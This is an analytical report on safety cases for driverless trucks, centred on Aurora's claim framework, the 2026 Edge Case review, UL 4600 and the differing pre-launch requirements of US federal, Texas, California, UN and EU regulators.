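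Completeness matters at levels 2 and 3, where the argument is that the truck handles A, B and C, that nothing else matters, and that the truck is therefore safe. Tests can support the first premise, but the second needs other evidence. A developer might compare its hazard analysis with a catalogue of traffic situations, or show that its supervised trucks rarely meet a new kind of object.

*The Open Safety Case Framework* describes safety goals as measures against the hazards that engineers have identified. A hazard that nobody has identified has no goal, claim or evidence, and the safety case can look finished without it.

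The lowest-level claims in a safety case matter too, because a vague claim is easy to satisfy. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on these claims in 2025. According to *Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025), they should be detailed, testable statements backed by hard evidence.

### Aurora's five claims

Aurora divides its top claim, that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", into five others. Aurora (2023) words them roughly as follows:

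1. Proficient: the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
2. Fail-safe: it is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures.
3. Continuously improving: the company evaluates and resolves all identified safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk.
4. Resilient: the vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
5. Trustworthy: the company itself is trustworthy.

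The third claim covers only "identified" issues, so Aurora could satisfy it while its trucks still had a dangerous weakness that nobody had found. That weakness would make the first claim false.

Aurora picks the claims that apply to each vehicle and use. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Without an operator, Aurora no longer needs the claims about hiring and training operators, but it needs others, such as the claim that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

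At Aurora, a team defines in advance what would satisfy each claim and then collects the evidence. Other employees, called Safety Case Leads, assess the evidence and can demand more before they close the claim. If the system fails a test of a requirement, Aurora can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accept the risk. A closed safety case can therefore contain known risks that the board has accepted. Some of these risks are unavoidable, because no truck on a public road can be entirely free of risk.

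At the end of October 2024, about six months before the launch, Aurora reported 97% progress towards closing its driverless safety case. This figure measures how much of the work was done and is a poor guide to the risk, because the last 3% could include the hardest claims. Outsiders can't judge this themselves, since Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework but not the supporting evidence.

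### Reopening the case

A safety case applies to a particular vehicle in particular conditions. When Aurora adds a route, a capability or new hardware, it has to check which claims still hold. If trucks that drove only by day start driving at night, for example, claims about the brakes may still hold, but claims about detecting debris need new evidence.

Aurora extended its driverless service to night driving in the summer of 2025. According to Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025), its trucks had carried more than 3,000 loads at night over 700,000 miles since the start of 2023, all with operators on board. The company also reconstructed several truck crashes from the Dallas–Houston route in simulation, varying details such as time of day, speed and distance.

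This is a sensible combination, but 700,000 miles without a particular kind of failure would show only that the failure probably happens fewer than about four times per million miles. Even that assumes the software stayed the same for two and a half years and the operators never prevented the failure by taking over.

Aurora starts new routes with supervised trips. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo, a route of more than 400 miles, and a plan to validate it for driverless trucks in the same quarter. Validating a route that quickly is possible only if most of the evidence from earlier routes still applies. Aurora argued that its system was now general enough to expand across the southern United States. The argument is fairly convincing for changing lanes and following other vehicles, which are much the same on any interstate. It is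 weaker for the list of hazards, because a few weeks of driving won't reveal the rare hazards on a new road.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Beuse and Lieu explain that it is meant to ensure an "acceptably thorough consideration of safety" during design and throughout the vehicle's life. It sets no maximum crash rate. It deliberately excludes test drives with a human supervisor, so Aurora had to write its own safety claims for those drives.

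The standard gives engineers long lists of things to consider and requires them to justify leaving out any of the important ones. It does not require a complete list of hazards, but engineers must address what they may have missed and keep checking in service whether the claims remain true.

These checks rely on safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to give early warning. Aurora's example is hard braking. One instance may be the right response to a surprise, but if the rate rises, something has probably changed and engineers should investigate. For the tyre tread, a developer could count jolts that can't be attributed to a detected object. This count might show that trucks are driving over things they don't detect, even if nobody had thought of flat black rubber.

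### Why the legal test is not a complete list

American law defines vehicle safety as protecting people from "unreasonable risk", and European and UN rules use a similar test. A complete list of failure modes is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass it. A truck can pass with unlisted failures if they are rare enough in total, but it should not pass if its developer has listed every failure and left a serious one unaddressed.

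Somebody still has to decide how much risk is unreasonable. A developer can measure its trucks against average human drivers, a careful and competent driver, or a fixed number. Aurora writes that it will have set an acceptable level of performance before any driverless launch, but its safety report doesn't give the level.

The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing such a system to market. At 65 miles per hour, that is one death per 650 million miles. Large trucks in the United States are involved in one fatal crash about every 63 million miles, so the European figure is roughly ten times as strict, although it is meant for different roads and counts deaths instead of crashes. Demonstrating the European rate by driving alone would take about two billion miles without a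 death, which would take the fleet of 200 trucks in the earlier examples almost a century.

A developer therefore has to argue for such a number by adding up estimates for each known hazard and an allowance for those it has missed. That allowance is the least certain part of the total and the easiest to set conveniently low.

A vehicle with a low average crash rate can still have a defect that warrants a recall. Waymo recalled its robotaxis for entering closed freeway lanes, although no one had been hurt and the cars had a low crash rate overall. This is a sensible way to judge safety, because road workers shouldn't have to accept a new danger in exchange for fewer crashes elsewhere.

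### The 2026 review by Edge Case

In early 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, to review its safety case. The review took three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It compared them with NHTSA's list of safety elements and with standards and guidance that included UL 4600, ISO 26262 and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's work on safety cases.

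Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". According to its announcement, the review confirmed that Aurora's claims "are backed by hard facts".

The first conclusion is credible and useful, but it is about the quality of the safety case, not how often the trucks will crash. The second is hard to assess because the announcement doesn't give the size of the sample or any weaknesses the reviewers found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they picked 50 of 500 claims at random and that five of the 500 had poor evidence. There would be a 59% chance that the sample missed all five. Reviewers can improve on this by choosing the riskiest claims, but a sample of existing claims can't include one that Aurora forgot to make, which only the review of the structure could reveal.

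The announcement lists ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning parts, but not ISO 21448, which covers hazards from inadequate design. The list ends with "and more", so the reviewers may also have used ISO 21448.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The announcement discloses this and states that he has no role in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*, in *Truck News*, reports the same assurance from Aurora. The assurance may well be true, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the reviewers know who sits on their board. Edge Case also sells assessments to other developers, such as the truck company Torc (Torc, 2025), so it has a general interest in keeping developers as customers.

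Even an independent reviewer can't guarantee that a safety case covers everything. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. Waymo began carrying the public on freeways that month, and within a year its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes 24 times. The audit may still have been accurate, because it compared the programme with industry best practices and standards. A sound programme can produce a safety case that fails to account for how a car will behave near a line of cones.

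### What regulators required at the end of 2026

The main difference between regulators is whether anyone outside the company has to examine the safety evidence before the truck runs.

| Place | Before a truck hauls freight without a driver | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies that the truck meets the ordinary vehicle standards | The company; regulators can investigate later |
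| Texas | The company submits written statements and gives the state police a plan for emergency services | The company; the state checks that the application is complete |
| California | The company completes test miles, prepares a safety case and obtains permits | The company, then the state's DMV |
| UN regulation | The manufacturer passes an audit, an assessment of its safety case, and tests | A national approval authority |
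| European Union | The manufacturer obtains type approval for the automated driving system | A national approval authority and its technical experts |

#### The federal government

There is no federal performance standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a voluntary self-assessment covering 12 safety topics, and it can investigate defects and demand recalls. Federal rules for trucking companies still apply, which is why Aurora needed an exemption to use warning beacons instead of triangles.

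On 22 May 2026, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The bill would require safety cases for commercial automated vehicles, according to *The BUILD America 250 Act* by Sidley, another law firm. It would also replace varying state rules with national performance standards, which the transport department would have two years to write, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*.

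The full House never voted on it. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will instead extend the current highway law and leave the matter to the Congress that convenes in January 2027, which may start over.

A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set safety standards for automated vehicles and override state laws on them. A House panel advanced it in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft didn't require companies to routinely submit their safety cases to the government, Smart Cities Dive reported. If nobody outside the company reads the safety case, requiring one adds little to what the leading developers already do.

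#### Texas

Most driverless truck miles are in Texas. Companies there have needed state authorisation only since 28 May 2026, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Aurora had been running driverless trucks in the state for about a year by then.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires a company or manufacturer applying for authorisation to state in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic laws, has a recording device, complies with federal law, is registered and insured, and can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The department "shall approve" a complete application. Texas requires no safety case or minimum number of test miles, and the authorisation does not expire.

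The requirement for a minimal risk condition applies only when a failure leaves the system unable to drive, so it doesn't cover a truck that misclassifies a tyre tread as asphalt.

The law lets the department act faster when a company fails to update a document than when its truck endangers the public. For the outdated document, the department can suspend the company's authorisation immediately. For the dangerous truck, it must first send a notice and give the company a "reasonable period" to correct the problem. The company then certifies that it has done so and explains how.

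#### California

Until April 2026, California did not allow automated trucks of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads. The new rules let companies apply for permits first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to operate commercially. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each testing phase, ten times as many as cars. Companies must also prepare a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations.

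The driverless phase alone requires about as many miles as Aurora had driven without a driver by October 2026. That is far too few to show that fatal crashes are rare, so the safety case has to show it, and much depends on how well the DMV can judge safety cases.

California also has more ways to respond once trucks are running. Companies must report system failures, hard braking, stuck vehicles and miles driven. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

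#### The UN and the EU

Under the UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, authorities audit how a manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case, and run or witness tests on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report problems. Countries that use UN approvals can accept one another's decisions. The United States does not use them because its manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

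The EU's 2022 regulation is similar and covers goods vehicles that drive themselves on a fixed route between two hubs, which is close to what Aurora does in Texas. A national authority must approve the system before the manufacturer can sell it, and member states still decide where such vehicles may operate. These rules give outsiders the most say before launch. But the authority depends largely on the manufacturer's documents, and its own tests can cover only a small share of the situations on any list.

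### Companies judging their own cases

In most of the United States, the company that wants to launch a driverless truck also decides whether it is safe enough. In its release process, Aurora considers the safety case alongside commercial performance and business and legal questions. Its leaders, even if sincere, may find it easier to accept a risk when a launch date is close.

Beuse and Lieu gave the industry's reply in 2023, arguing that governments should not make safety cases mandatory because companies would then write them to satisfy the rules and stop using them to look for problems in their own work. One example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people. An official review found that the safety case had been a careless paperwork exercise that missed the danger, even though an outside adviser had been involved.

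But the history of safety cases also supports the opposite conclusion. Lieu (2021) begins a list of industries that use them with the Cullen Report of 1990, the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion, which killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, which had to accept them before a platform could operate. Aurora seems to have softened its position. *Driverless, not ruleless* (Interiano, 2026), written for the company, welcomed two federal bills that would deal with safety cases, among other things.

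Outsiders can check a safety case without mastering all of its hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence, which isn't realistic. A regulator could pick thirty claims, including the claim that the hazard list is complete enough, and ask for all the supporting material. It could also choose the outside reviewer, have the developer pay, and publish how many claims the reviewer checked and how many fell short.
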